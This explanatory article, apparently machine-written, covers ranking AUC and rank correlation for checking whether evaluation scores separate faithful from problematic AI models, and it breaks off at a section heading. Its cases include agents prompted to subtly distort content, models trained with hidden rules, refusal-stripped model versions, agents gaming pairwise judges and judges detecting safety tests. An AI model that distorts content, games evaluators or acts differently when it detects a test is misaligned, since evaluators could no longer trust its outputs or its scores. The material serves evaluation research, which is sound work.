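# Ranking AUC and rank correlation as tests of whether evaluation scores separate faithful from problematic AI models

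## The question the three statistics are meant to answer

Researchers use ranking AUC, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau to check whether the scores from an AI evaluation are meaningful. An evaluation ranks a group of models. Rho and tau compare that ranking with a second ranking of the same models, perhaps from a fresh set of test questions. Ranking AUC (AUC stands for "area under the curve") compares it with a division of the models, fixed in advance, into faithful ones, which do the task accurately, and problematic ones, which distort content, misbehave or make little effort. All three statistics have a maximum of 1 and may appear in adjacent rows of a results table, so they are easy to mistake for versions of one result.

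### From a table of scores to one number per model

Almost any evaluation is based on a table with one row per system, one column per test item, and a record in each cell of how that system did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI systems, calls this table a response matrix. An item can be an exam question, a programming task, an article to summarise or an attack prompt meant to draw out harmful output. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, has 134 systems and 500 items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight benchmarks.

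A row can be a language model alone, a model together with the software that lets it use tools, or a model under a particular prompt, which some researchers call an agent. Two rows can therefore have the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

The table may also be missing some scores. In LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems, scores for 72 models fill only 88.8% of the cells, because the older models ran on earlier and shorter versions of the problem set. An evaluation is dense when it scores nearly all combinations of model and item, and sparse when it scores only a fraction of them. Sparse evaluations need fewer scores, but a model that happens to get easy items will look better than it is.

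Averaging each row gives one number per model, the per-model average, and sorting those numbers gives a ranking. Here is an invented case with four models and four items, scored from 0 to 1:

| Model | Label | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | faithful | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| B | faithful | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| C | problematic | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
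| D | problematic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

### Separation, repeatability and the size of gaps

Separation is the degree to which the faithful models score above the problematic ones in the last column. The table holds four pairs made of one faithful and one problematic model. The faithful model has the higher average in three of them, and the exception is B, which scores below C. Ranking AUC is the share of such pairs in which the faithful model scores higher, here 0.75. It is 1 when every faithful model outranks every problematic one, and it averages 0.5 when the models are ranked at random.

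Nobody can compute this without labels, however large the table is. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which studies how strict a test for releasing models should be, makes the same point about error rates. Measuring how often a test passes unacceptable models requires knowing which models are unacceptable, and a leaderboard of scores does not contain that information.

Rho and tau instead measure whether the ordering repeats. Suppose the same four models take four new items and average 0.72, 0.53, 0.61 and 0.33. The order is again A, C, B, D, so rho and tau both equal 1. B is still wrongly ranked below C, but this doesn't lower either statistic because neither uses the labels.

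Repeatability is still worth checking because it often fails. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes a ranking of ten models in which the top two swap places when a colleague reruns the evaluation with a slightly different prompt template, random seed or group of annotators. A ranking that unstable can hardly be about the models. But a repeatable measurement can still be wrong, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The companion chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, gives the example of a coding benchmark that produces almost the same ranking on every run. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The ranking is stable because it reflects what the models have memorised, which doesn't change between runs.

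Researchers who want to shorten a benchmark use rho and tau in much the same way. They predict each model's full score from a few items and then correlate the predicted ranking with the true one. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) prefers the two rank statistics to ordinary correlation because they do not depend on raw scores.

The same property means that ranking AUC and rank correlation also don't measure how large the gaps between models are. If the averages in the invented table were changed to 0.52 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.51 for C and 0.49 for D, ranking AUC would still be 0.75 and the rank correlation with the original table would still be 1, although the best and worst models would be only 0.03 apart. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) states the general rule that any transformation that preserves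 the order leaves rank correlation unchanged. The same is true of ranking AUC, which depends only on which of two models scores higher.

Gap size therefore needs its own measure. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a "discriminability score", which multiplies the spread of the scores, relative to their mean, by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02. All six pairs in the invented table differ by more than that, but after the squeeze only A and D do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) instead estimates, for each pair of models, the probability that one is really better than the other. That probability can be close to one half even when a leaderboard ranks one model above the other.

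### TVD-MI: a score without an answer key

Two linked studies from Stanford University compare separation and repeatability on the same data. In the earlier study, *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2026) looked for a way to evaluate AI output where no reliable answer key exists, such as peer reviews of scientific papers. They chose ten tasks, or domains, spanning translation, summarisation and peer review, and prompted the language model GPT-4o-mini in about 30 different ways for each. For news articles, one prompt asked for an accurate summary in three or four bullet points. Another asked for the same but with numbers, places or outcomes subtly changed, and a third allowed no more than five words per bullet. Each prompt defines one agent, which counts as faithful or problematic depending on what the prompt asks for.

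Researchers commonly score such output by showing another language model two responses and asking which is better. In *Measuring Information Step-by-Step*, a set of slides on the project, Robertson (2026) objects that agents can game this question. Robertson and Koyejo instead had their critic, again GPT-4o-mini, judge whether two responses came from the same source (the same article, sentence or paper). The prompt told the critic to look for shared details and for overlap that would be unlikely between responses to different sources. Two accurate summaries of one article will share names and findings. A summary with altered facts will share fewer, and a generic one hardly any.

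The critic sees true pairs, in which two agents have responded to the same item, and shuffled pairs, in which they have responded to different items. The score is the true-positive rate, which is the share of true pairs that the critic accepts as having one source, minus the false-positive rate, which is the share of shuffled pairs that it wrongly accepts. For example, if the critic sees ten pairs of each kind from two careful agents and accepts eight true pairs and two shuffled ones, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If one of the agents is replaced with one whose summaries would fit nearly any article, the critic might accept four true pairs and three shuffled ones, for a score of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Subtracting the false-positive rate ensures that a critic that accepts everything scores 1 − 1 = 0.

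The same quantity can also be written as the true-positive rate plus the true-negative rate minus 1. Robertson uses this form in an example that gives +0.33, the value a critic would get by correctly judging two thirds of the true pairs and two thirds of the shuffled ones.

The score, TVD-MI, is short for total variation distance mutual information. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here the two distributions are those of true pairs and shuffled pairs, so the distance equals the advantage that the best possible critic would have in telling them apart. A real critic can do no better, so its score is a lower bound on that distance. In theory, cutting, garbling or otherwise processing a response can never increase the information it shares with other responses, which is a reason to expect faithful agents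 to score well.

Agents can share information without being correct, though. In *We Let an LLM Design Its Own Evaluation of 50 Other LLMs*, Robertson (2026) had 50 agents compute how long a journal takes to reach decisions. Of the 36 that finished, 31 counted from the third review, as the journal's stated policy does, and five counted from the first. A score of this type, computed from yes-or-no questions about each output, revealed the split without requiring anyone to know which group was right. Agents that all made the same mistake would look highly informative about one another. We therefore need data to tell whether the faithful agents in a given pool have higher TVD-MI scores, and ranking AUC tests this. In the earlier study, Robertson and Koyejo mainly measured the size of the gap between the two groups, using Cohen's d, the difference between their mean scores in units of their spread.

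The researchers convert the scores for pairs of agents into a table of agents by items. Each entry is an agent's average score on one item across its comparisons with all the other agents. With 30 agents, each entry averages 29 comparisons. If each comparison rests on one true pair and one shuffled pair, its score can only be 1 (the critic was right about both), 0 (right about one) or −1 (wrong about both). An agent with seventeen ones, ten zeros and two minus ones would score 15/29, or about 0.52, on that item. Averaging an agent's entries over all items gives its per-model average.

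An agent's score therefore depends on which other agents are included. Removing a few agents that write generic text will tend to raise the averages of the rest, even though the text from those remaining agents is the same.

### The comparison of dense and sparse scoring

Comparing every agent with every other takes many calls to the critic. With *k* agents there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs at least two judgements per item (Robertson, 2025, *From TVD Mutual Information to Item Response Theory*). For 30 agents and 200 items, that is at least 435 × 2 × 200 = 174,000 calls.

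The later study asks how much of this work one can skip. Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, reused the responses and critic judgements of the earlier project in three domains:

| Domain | Task | Agents | Items | Cells (agents × items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | summarising medical texts | 30 | 200 | 6,000 |
| OPUS | translating text | 31 | 186 | 5,766 |
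| ICLR | reviewing machine-learning conference papers | 29 | 100 | 2,900 |

(Robertson's text has the critic deciding whether two responses come from the same agent. The prompt in the earlier study, which produced the data, asks about the same task or source.)

Robertson set aside a random 20% of the cells for testing. The "dense" condition uses the other 80%, minus the 6–13% of entries that the original project never scored. The sparse condition uses 33% of the table, so each agent has scores on about 66 items in PubMed and 33 in ICLR. Robertson describes this as three times fewer evaluations, which is correct relative to a complete table, but the reduction from the 80% baseline is a factor of about 2.4. The sparse cells are drawn at random, with the requirement that every agent keeps at least three items and every item at least three agents. The filled cells must also connect all agents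 and items into one network, because otherwise there would be no common scale.

With two thirds of the cells empty, two agents may have few items in common, and luck in the draw could decide which looks better. Robertson corrects for this with a model from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. It treats each score as approximately the agent's ability minus the item's difficulty,

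*s*ᵢⱼ ≈ *θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ,

where *θ*ᵢ is the ability of agent *i* and *b*ⱼ the difficulty of item *j*. Fitting the model once to the dense data and once to the sparse data yields two ability estimates for each agent.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau compare those two sets of estimates. They show whether an evaluator who collects only a third of the table would get the same ranking of agents as from the dense data. Robertson writes that ranking AUC "tests whether per-agent average scores can distinguish faithful from problematic agents". Each agent's score is averaged over items, so the statistic concerns whole agents rather than single responses. Robertson reports all three statistics for PubMed, with ranking AUC for both the dense and the sparse data, but omits tau from the comparison across the three domains. Only ranking AUC uses the labels, which Robertson took from the earlier study, and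 on PubMed it covers only some of the 30 agents.

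## Choosing and labelling the models to be separated

A ranking AUC depends on both the score and the validation pool, which is the set of labelled models on which researchers test the score. Changing the pool can change the AUC a lot, even if the items and the scoring rule stay the same. With a third of the table scored, Robertson found ranking AUCs of 0.967 for summaries of medical texts, 0.938 for translations and 0.646 for peer reviews, and attributed the differences to how hard the agents in each domain are to tell apart.

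Researchers have to choose the models and decide which are problematic. They have done this by giving one model many different prompts, making a model misbehave and comparing it with the original, and pairing models of equal capability that differ in one safety property.

### One model under many prompts

Robertson and Koyejo sort their agents into four categories according to what each prompt asks for:

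| Category | Instruction | Examples from news summaries | Summarisation agents | Translation agents | Peer-review agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | do the task accurately | cover all important aspects; keep a neutral tone | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Style | keep the content, change the presentation | academic; poetic; bureaucratic | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Strategic | distort the content | alter details; flip the sentiment; misattribute quotes | 10 | 4 | 8 |
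| Low effort | do as little as possible | a generic summary that would fit many articles | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The registered plan kept the four categories of agent separate. They were merged into two during the analysis, with faithful and style agents labelled "good faith" and strategic and low-effort agents labelled problematic.

A pool like this takes little work to build, and its agents have the same knowledge and ability because they share an underlying model. Its weakness is that the agents are labelled by their instructions rather than their outputs. A model told to mislead may do it badly or hardly at all, and some instructions fit their category loosely. One translation agent is labelled faithful even though it was told to add numerical information wherever possible, which can lead it to add content that the source lacks. Another is labelled low effort because it was told to use words that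 a child could understand.

The labels are even less reliable in peer review, because each agent worked in two stages. It first took notes on the paper as its prompt directed, then turned them into a full review using a template shared by all agents. The low-effort agent was told to limit its notes to two or three sentences per section, but was not told to keep its review short. Its average TVD-MI score was 0.894, almost the same as the standard faithful agent's 0.901. An agent that subtly altered the paper's results scored 0.893. The real human reviews, which the taxonomy lists as faithful, scored 0.818, below both of these problematic agents.

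The human reviews are one of four members of the faithful group, so they take part in a quarter of the faithful-problematic pairs. If they had ranked below every problematic agent, ranking AUC could not have exceeded 0.75. They ranked above at least one, an agent that misrepresented the paper's methods and scored 0.758. Robertson does not list the agents behind the figure of 0.646, so it is unclear how much the human reviews contributed to it.

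It is unclear whether style agents, such as one that writes poetic summaries, should count as faithful. Robertson and Koyejo count them as good faith when computing Cohen's d, but their AUC analysis uses only faithful and problematic agents. Robertson's ranking AUC for PubMed also leaves them out, and rests on 4 faithful and 15 problematic agents out of 30. Excluding them is defensible because several style prompts are borderline. One told a summariser to use technical language to the point of obscuring the content, and another told a reviewer to gloss over a paper's limitations. But the remaining pool has fewer ambiguous cases than an evaluator would meet in practice, where many models are neither scrupulous nor deceptive. If the ten style agents had been grouped with the four faithful ones, they would have supplied 10/14, or 71%, of the pairs, and the AUC would mostly have measured whether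 style agents outscore problematic ones.

Robertson's appendix describes a quite different pool, but it is probably wrong. It names GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all with standard prompts, as the four faithful agents. It also lists 15 strategic agents, which do things like swapping synonyms and reordering sentences, and 5 low-effort ones. Robertson reused the responses from the earlier study, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote everything except the human texts. The count of 15 problematic agents also matches the earlier taxonomy (10 strategic plus 5 low-effort), whereas the problematic agents listed in the appendix add up to 20.

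If the faithful group consisted of four different large models, a high AUC could partly reflect their ability or writing habits. If GPT-4o-mini wrote everything, those explanations are mostly ruled out, but the result then concerns one model following different instructions, so it is weaker evidence about models that differ in their training.

### A model and its misbehaving copy

Safety researchers often want to know whether a score responds to a particular kind of misbehaviour. They can test this by comparing a model organism, which is a model they have deliberately given a known trait, with the same model without the trait.

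*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check an Anthropic tool that turns a description of a behaviour into test conversations. One AI model invents scenarios and holds the conversations with the model under test. A judge model then rates how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The main score is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations rated 7 or higher.

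The researchers wrote ten system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), each giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 one odd trait. For each trait they ran 50 conversations with the prompted model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. They hid the system prompt from the judge and from the model that held the conversations. The prompted model had a clearly higher elicitation rate for nine of the ten traits. In the chart Anthropic published with the tool, the rate for the "defend objects" trait is around 70% with the prompt and close to zero without it.

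The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the prompted one. In the runs where the tool had example transcripts to work from, the ordinary model's rate was higher, at about 65% against 57%. The mistake was in labelling the ordinary model as free of the trait, not in the score. Any pool that counts production models as faithful by default can be mislabelled in the same way.

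Each of the ten traits has its own score, which the researchers tested on a single pair of models, so nine out of ten is also not a ranking AUC of 0.9. The size of the gap depended on the tool's settings too. The two models differed by about 1 point on a trait called "increasing pep" when GPT-5 held the conversations, and by about 6 points when other models did.

To check the judge against people, Gupta and colleagues also hand-rated 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and compared their ratings with those of 11 candidate judges. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman's rho of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rho of 0.86 means that the judge and the human raters put the 40 transcripts in a similar order, but it doesn't show that Bloom ranks models correctly.

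Bloom's organisms differ from the originals only in their system prompt. Other researchers train the trait into the model, which is closer to how a real problem might arise but can damage the model in other ways. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality, but reached only 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot tell their written reasoning from the original's. In another published collection, two organisms both showed the intended behaviour at a rate of 71%, but one fell into repetition on ordinary chat questions.

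If an evaluation score places such organisms below the original, it may reflect their broken prose. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost quality by retraining the organisms with a different method. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, fixed a data error that had made some of its models write invented user messages. Three of the retrained models then kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests.

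A blind baseline can show when separation comes from how the groups were chosen. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) applies one to the related problem of detecting whether a model saw certain texts in training. Classifiers that used only the texts, without querying the model, reached an AUC of about 0.95 because the seen and unseen texts came from different sources. When both groups came from the same source, the blind AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54.

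The equivalent for a validation pool is to rank the models by something unrelated to faithfulness, such as response length. In Robertson and Koyejo's news task, the standard faithful agent averaged 105.7 words per summary, while the agent limited to five words per bullet averaged 15.2, so a word count would separate those two perfectly. The correlation between length and their information-based scores stayed below 0.4 in absolute value, so length is unlikely to explain their results as a whole.

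### Pairs matched on capability

General ability is harder to rule out than length, because evaluators often expect it to correlate with what they want to measure. If all the faithful models in a pool are large and all the problematic ones are small, a mathematics test could have a ranking AUC of 1.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, designed their pool to avoid this. Their tool, SimpleAudit, compares the safety of models in settings that have no labelled benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. An auditor model questions the model under test over several turns, a judge grades the transcript from 0 (worst) to 4, and the average over scenarios is rescaled to 0–100. To check the tool, they compared each of three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, to an "abliterated" version, made by removing the internal direction that makes the model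 refuse harmful requests. The two versions should be about equally capable but differ in whether they refuse.

For each size, the researchers made ten runs with the safe version and ten with the altered one, which gives 100 pairs of runs. With a 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge, the AUC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. A single low-scoring safe run accounts for the 0.98. Across the four combinations of auditor and judge that the researchers considered reliable, the AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

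They did not pool the sizes, because some safety-relevant properties vary with capability and a pooled AUC would partly measure that. Some invented scores show what can happen:

| Size | Safe version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 30 |
| Large | 80 | 60 |

Within each size, the safe model scores better than the altered one, so the AUC is 1 for both sizes. Pooling adds two comparisons across sizes. The large safe model scores better than the small altered one, but the small safe model scores worse than the large altered one, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. An unbalanced pool can instead inflate the AUC. With only the large safe model and the small altered one, the AUC is 1, but it would also be 1 for a score that measured only size. Size mattered in the real data too, because when Gautam and colleagues analysed the safe models alone, which differ only in size, the choice of model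 still accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of auditor or judge.

Such tight control makes the test narrow because, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge, removing refusals produces only one kind of unsafe model. A score that simply counted refusals would probably do well on this pool but could miss a model that confidently gives false advice.

The AUC can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of the audit. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing the 35-billion-parameter auditor with the 122-billion-parameter one lowered the AUC for the smallest model from 0.970 to 0.890. The stronger auditor applied more pressure, which lowered the safe version's scores, while the altered version's scores were already near the bottom and could not fall much further.

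The relationship between capability and safety seems to depend on which models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a rank correlation of −0.45 between capability and a misalignment measure in 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 when 19 newer models were added, and +0.07 among the newer models alone. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety between developers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will choose harmful tools, found capability and unsafe behaviour largely unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable and most unsafe models it compared, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly capable but much less prone to unsafe choices.

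So capability is not always a confounder, but researchers cannot assume that a correlation found in one set of models will hold in another. They need to check whether capability is a confounder in the set they are using, either by matching models as SimpleAudit does or by computing the ranking AUC of a capability benchmark on the same labels.

### How the mix of problematic models sets the result

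Even with perfect labels and matched capability, ranking AUC depends on how many problematic models of each type are in the pool. Suppose there are *f* faithful models and *n* problematic ones, of which *n*₁ are of type 1, *n*₂ of type 2, and so on. The faithful models form *f* × *n*₁ pairs with type 1 and win a share AUC₁ of them, counting ties as half. They form *f* × *n*₂ pairs with type 2 and win a share AUC₂. Adding up the wins and dividing by all *f* × *n* pairs cancels *f* and leaves

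AUC = (*n*₁/*n*) × AUC₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × AUC₂ + …

The overall figure is therefore an average of the AUCs against each type, weighted by that type's share of the problematic group.

In an invented example, a score ranks the faithful model higher in 28 of the 40 possible pairings of 4 faithful models with 10 strategic ones. Low-effort models are easy to spot, and the score ranks every faithful model above all of them. In this example, a model's score does not depend on which other models are in the pool.

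| Strategic models | Low-effort models | Pairs | Pairs won | Ranking AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 15 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 30 | 160 | 148 | 0.925 |

The AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.925 although the score is unchanged and detects strategic models no better in the last row than in the first. Prompts for lazy summaries are easy to write, so a researcher could bring the AUC as close to 1 as they liked by adding more of them.

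Types do differ this much in real data. In Robertson and Koyejo's news summaries, the standard faithful agent had an average TVD-MI score of 0.702. The low-effort agent scored 0.386 and the agent that altered facts scored 0.371, so both are easy to tell apart from the faithful agent. But an agent that added hints of conspiracy scored 0.623, presumably because it kept most of the article's real details. A pool full of agents that add hints of conspiracy would be a much harder test than a pool full of agents that alter facts, though both types count as strategic.

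The mixture also varies between Robertson's domains. If the ranking AUCs follow the taxonomy of the earlier study, low-effort agents make up 5 of 15 problematic agents in summarisation (33%), 5 of 9 in translation (56%) and 5 of 13 in peer review (38%). Differences between the three AUCs could therefore come from the task, the mixture or both. Reporting a separate AUC for each problematic type would remove this ambiguity without new data, although each AUC would rest on fewer models.

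### Mixing tasks, sizes and sources

The simple weighted average holds when the set of faithful models stays fixed. If a pool contains several groups, each with its own faithful and problematic models, changing the mix of groups changes how often a faithful model from one group is compared with a problematic model from another. This can change which of two scores looks better.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) examines how the mix of tasks affects AUC comparisons between scores meant to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In one constructed example, a score gives wrong answers 4 points and correct answers 5 on the first task, 8 and 9 on the second, and 12 and 13 on the third. Within each task, every correct answer outscores every wrong one, so the AUC is 1. In an equal mix of the tasks, the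 correct and wrong answers being compared can each come from any of the three, which gives nine equally likely combinations. The correct answer has the higher score in only six of them, so the AUC falls to 0.67. For example, a correct answer on the first task gets 5 points, while a wrong answer on the third gets 12. A second score with an AUC of 0.71 on every task and every mix would have the lower AUC on each task but the higher AUC on the equal mix.

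Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur in practice by reanalysing 11,019 answers that one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, had given on four question-answering tasks. They compared 35 methods of estimating the model's uncertainty, in 595 pairs. On a held-out half of the data, one method beat the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs. In 66 of those 239, the other method came out ahead for some mixture of the tasks. All 66 reversals disappeared when the researchers put each method's scores on a common scale by converting them to approximate ranks within each task before mixing.

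The number 66 warrants caution because the researchers searched for mixtures that would produce a reversal, and real mixtures may be milder. The result also depended on how they marked answers as correct. Of 62 reversals they found in the first half of the data, only 13 held up in the second half under all three marking schemes. In 15 of 18 comparisons in a parallel study of image classification, one method won for every family of image corruption, and that method also won for every mixture of the families.

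Their units are single answers, but the same arithmetic applies to pools of models, with model sizes or families in place of tasks. An evaluation score that outperforms another within each family may not do so on the pooled models. Ranking models within each family first would prevent this reversal, much as SimpleAudit does by keeping sizes separate. But it would also discard real differences between families, and an evaluator will want to know if one developer's models are safer overall.

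The source of the comparison material can have a similar effect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models, acting as judges, can tell transcripts of safety tests from transcripts of ordinary use. The ordinary transcripts came from several models, and all the judges rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. Differences between the source models explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores, and the choice of sources could change the ranking of the judges. They recommend taking the ordinary transcripts from the same model family as the judge. Where that isn't possible, they adjust the scores for differences between sources.

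### Scores that depend on the rest of the pool

The weighted-average formula assumed that adding models does not change the existing scores. This is true of an exam with an answer key but not of TVD-MI, where new agents can change both the averages and the order of the existing agents.

In an invented example, X is a faithful summariser and Y is a strategic one that leaves out anything unflattering. X scores 0.6 against each careful agent and 0.4 against each agent that makes omissions like Y's. Y scores 0.5 against the careful agents and 0.6 against the omitters, because the omitters keep the same facts as Y. (The comparison of X with Y adds the same amount to both, so it can be left out.) With four careful agents and one omitter in the pool, X averages 0.56 and Y 0.52. With four more omitters, X falls to 0.49 and Y rises to 0.56, so the pair now counts against the score.

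Agents dropped from the AUC can therefore still influence it. Robertson leaves 11 of the 30 PubMed agents out of the ranking AUC, but all 30 help to determine the scores. Each faithful agent's score is an average over the 29 other agents, of which 15 are problematic and only 3 are faithful. This makes the test fairly demanding, since faithful agents cannot score well merely by agreeing with a faithful majority. But a pool with mostly faithful agents, or with many that distort the text in the same way, could give a different AUC for the same 19 agents. An evaluator could avoid this by scoring every model against a fixed panel of comparison agents. Adding new models would then leave the old scores unchanged, though all the scores would still be relative to that panel.

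## Computing ranking AUC

Once researchers have a labelled pool of models, they can compute its ranking AUC by hand:

1. Average each model's scores over the items to get one number per model.
2. If a higher score means worse behaviour, put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher always means more faithful.
3. Compare every faithful model with every problematic one.
4. Count 1 for each pair in which the faithful model has the higher average, ½ for each tie, and 0 for each pair in which the problematic model has the higher average.
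5. Divide the total by the number of pairs.

In symbols, if the *f* faithful models have averages *x*₁, *x*₂, … and the *n* problematic models have averages *y*₁, *y*₂, …, then

AUC = (1/*fn*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *S*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ),

where *S* is 1 if *x*ᵢ > *y*ⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if *x*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained the same scoring rule to radiologists, who wanted to know how well a person reading scans tells diseased patients from healthy ones.

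The second step matters because evaluation scores differ in direction. Bloom's elicitation rate rises with misbehaviour, so it needs the minus sign, while SimpleAudit already gives safer models higher scores. Researchers should choose the direction based on what the score is supposed to measure, before they look at the results. If they try both directions and keep the better one, the AUC will never be below 0.5, even for a meaningless score.

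### A worked example

Suppose three faithful models have averages of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.55, and four problematic models have averages of 0.70, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.28. These invented models form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs:

| | P1 (0.70) | P2 (0.55) | P3 (0.41) | P4 (0.28) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (0.82) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| F2 (0.64) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| F3 (0.55) | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |
| Total | 1 | 2½ | 3 | 3 | 9½ |

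The ranking AUC is 9.5/12, or 0.79.

The row totals show which faithful models account for the losses. F1 outranks all four problematic models (1.0), F2 outranks three (0.75), and F3 earns 2.5 out of 4 (0.625). *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), a paper on measures for classifiers, calls this share a concordance fraction. The AUC is the mean of the three fractions. Publishing them alongside the AUC would take only one extra column and let readers see whether the losses are spread across the faithful models or come from just one.

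### The Mann–Whitney statistic and the ROC curve

The total of 9.5 is the Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, which statisticians use to test whether values in one group tend to exceed those in another. Ranking AUC is *U* divided by the number of pairs, *fn*. *U* runs from 0 to *fn* in steps of one half (*Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, 2015), so a small pool allows only a few possible AUCs. If either group is empty, there are no pairs and the AUC is undefined.

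The link to *U* also gives a faster method for large pools. Rank all the models together from the lowest average to the highest, and give tied models the mean of the positions they occupy:

| Model | P4 | P3 | P2 | F3 | F2 | P1 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The faithful models' ranks add up to 7 + 5 + 3.5 = 15.5. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models below it, so this sum also counts each faithful model itself and each win of one faithful model over another. These extra counts always total 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for three faithful models, and *f*(*f* + 1)/2 for *f* faithful models. Subtracting them gives *U* = 15.5 − 6 = 9.5, as before.

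Some software ranking functions give all tied entries the smallest of their positions, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* warns that the identity then fails. Here F3 would get rank 3 instead of 3.5, and the AUC would incorrectly be 9/12 = 0.75.

The "curve" in "area under the curve" is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on it corresponds to a cut-off, and a model is accepted if its average is above that cut-off. The vertical axis is the share of faithful models accepted, and the horizontal axis is the share of problematic models accepted. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut-off is too high for any model to be accepted. As the cut-off falls, the curve moves up by 1/*f* each time a faithful model is accepted and right by 1/*n* each time a problematic one is.

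Each step to the right adds a strip of width 1/*n* to the area. Its height is the share of faithful models that have already passed and so outrank the problematic model now passing. In the example, P1 passes after only F1, so its strip has an area of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. P2 and F3 pass together, so the curve slopes from a height of 2/3 to 1 and adds 2.5/12. P3 and P4 add 3/12 each. The strips match the column totals of the grid, and their sum is again 9.5/12.

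Computing the area doesn't require choosing a cut-off or assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Hanley and McNeil considered the second point especially important because earlier summaries of ROC curves relied on that assumption and had made some researchers distrust the whole approach.

Their main example also shows how much ties can affect the AUC. One reader rated CT images from 109 patients, 51 with abnormalities and 58 without, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs give an AUC of 0.893. By the counts in their table, 310 of those pairs are tied, so giving ties no credit would lower the result to 0.841. Averages over hundreds of items will seldom tie, but an evaluation that marks only ten items as pass or fail allows just eleven different averages, so ties will be common.

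### Reading values of 1, 0.5 and below

When the AUC is 1, some cut-off separates the faithful and problematic models in the pool perfectly, but it may not work for new models. An AUC of 0.79 is a share of pairs, each containing one faithful and one problematic model, so it does not mean that the score classifies 79% of the models correctly. Comparing two such models is easier than judging a single model alone.

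Ranking AUC only detects a tendency for faithful models to score higher, so a score can be closely related to the labels and still have an AUC of 0.5, the average for random rankings. Suppose an evaluator ranks summarisers by the length of their summaries. The lazy models write very short summaries, an equal number of deceptive models write very long ones, and the faithful models fall in between. Every faithful model then outranks all the lazy models and none of the deceptive ones, so the AUC is exactly 0.5, even though length would identify every problematic model.

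An AUC below 0.5 means that problematic models tend to outrank faithful ones. Reversing the sign of the score changes the AUC to 1 − AUC, so 0.3 becomes 0.7. A researcher who decides to reverse a score after seeing its AUC needs to test the reversed score on a fresh pool of models, because the decision was based on the first pool. In a small pool, the AUC may also fall below 0.5 by chance, since a meaningless score produces an AUC below 0.5 about as often as above it.

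Real inversions occur. Robertson and Koyejo asked a language model which of two peer reviews was better without showing it the paper. On average, it ranked the problematic reviews above the good-faith ones. Reviews that misrepresented a paper's methods had a win rate of 0.913, compared with 0.383 for the real human reviews.

### Sixty pairs in the PubMed pool

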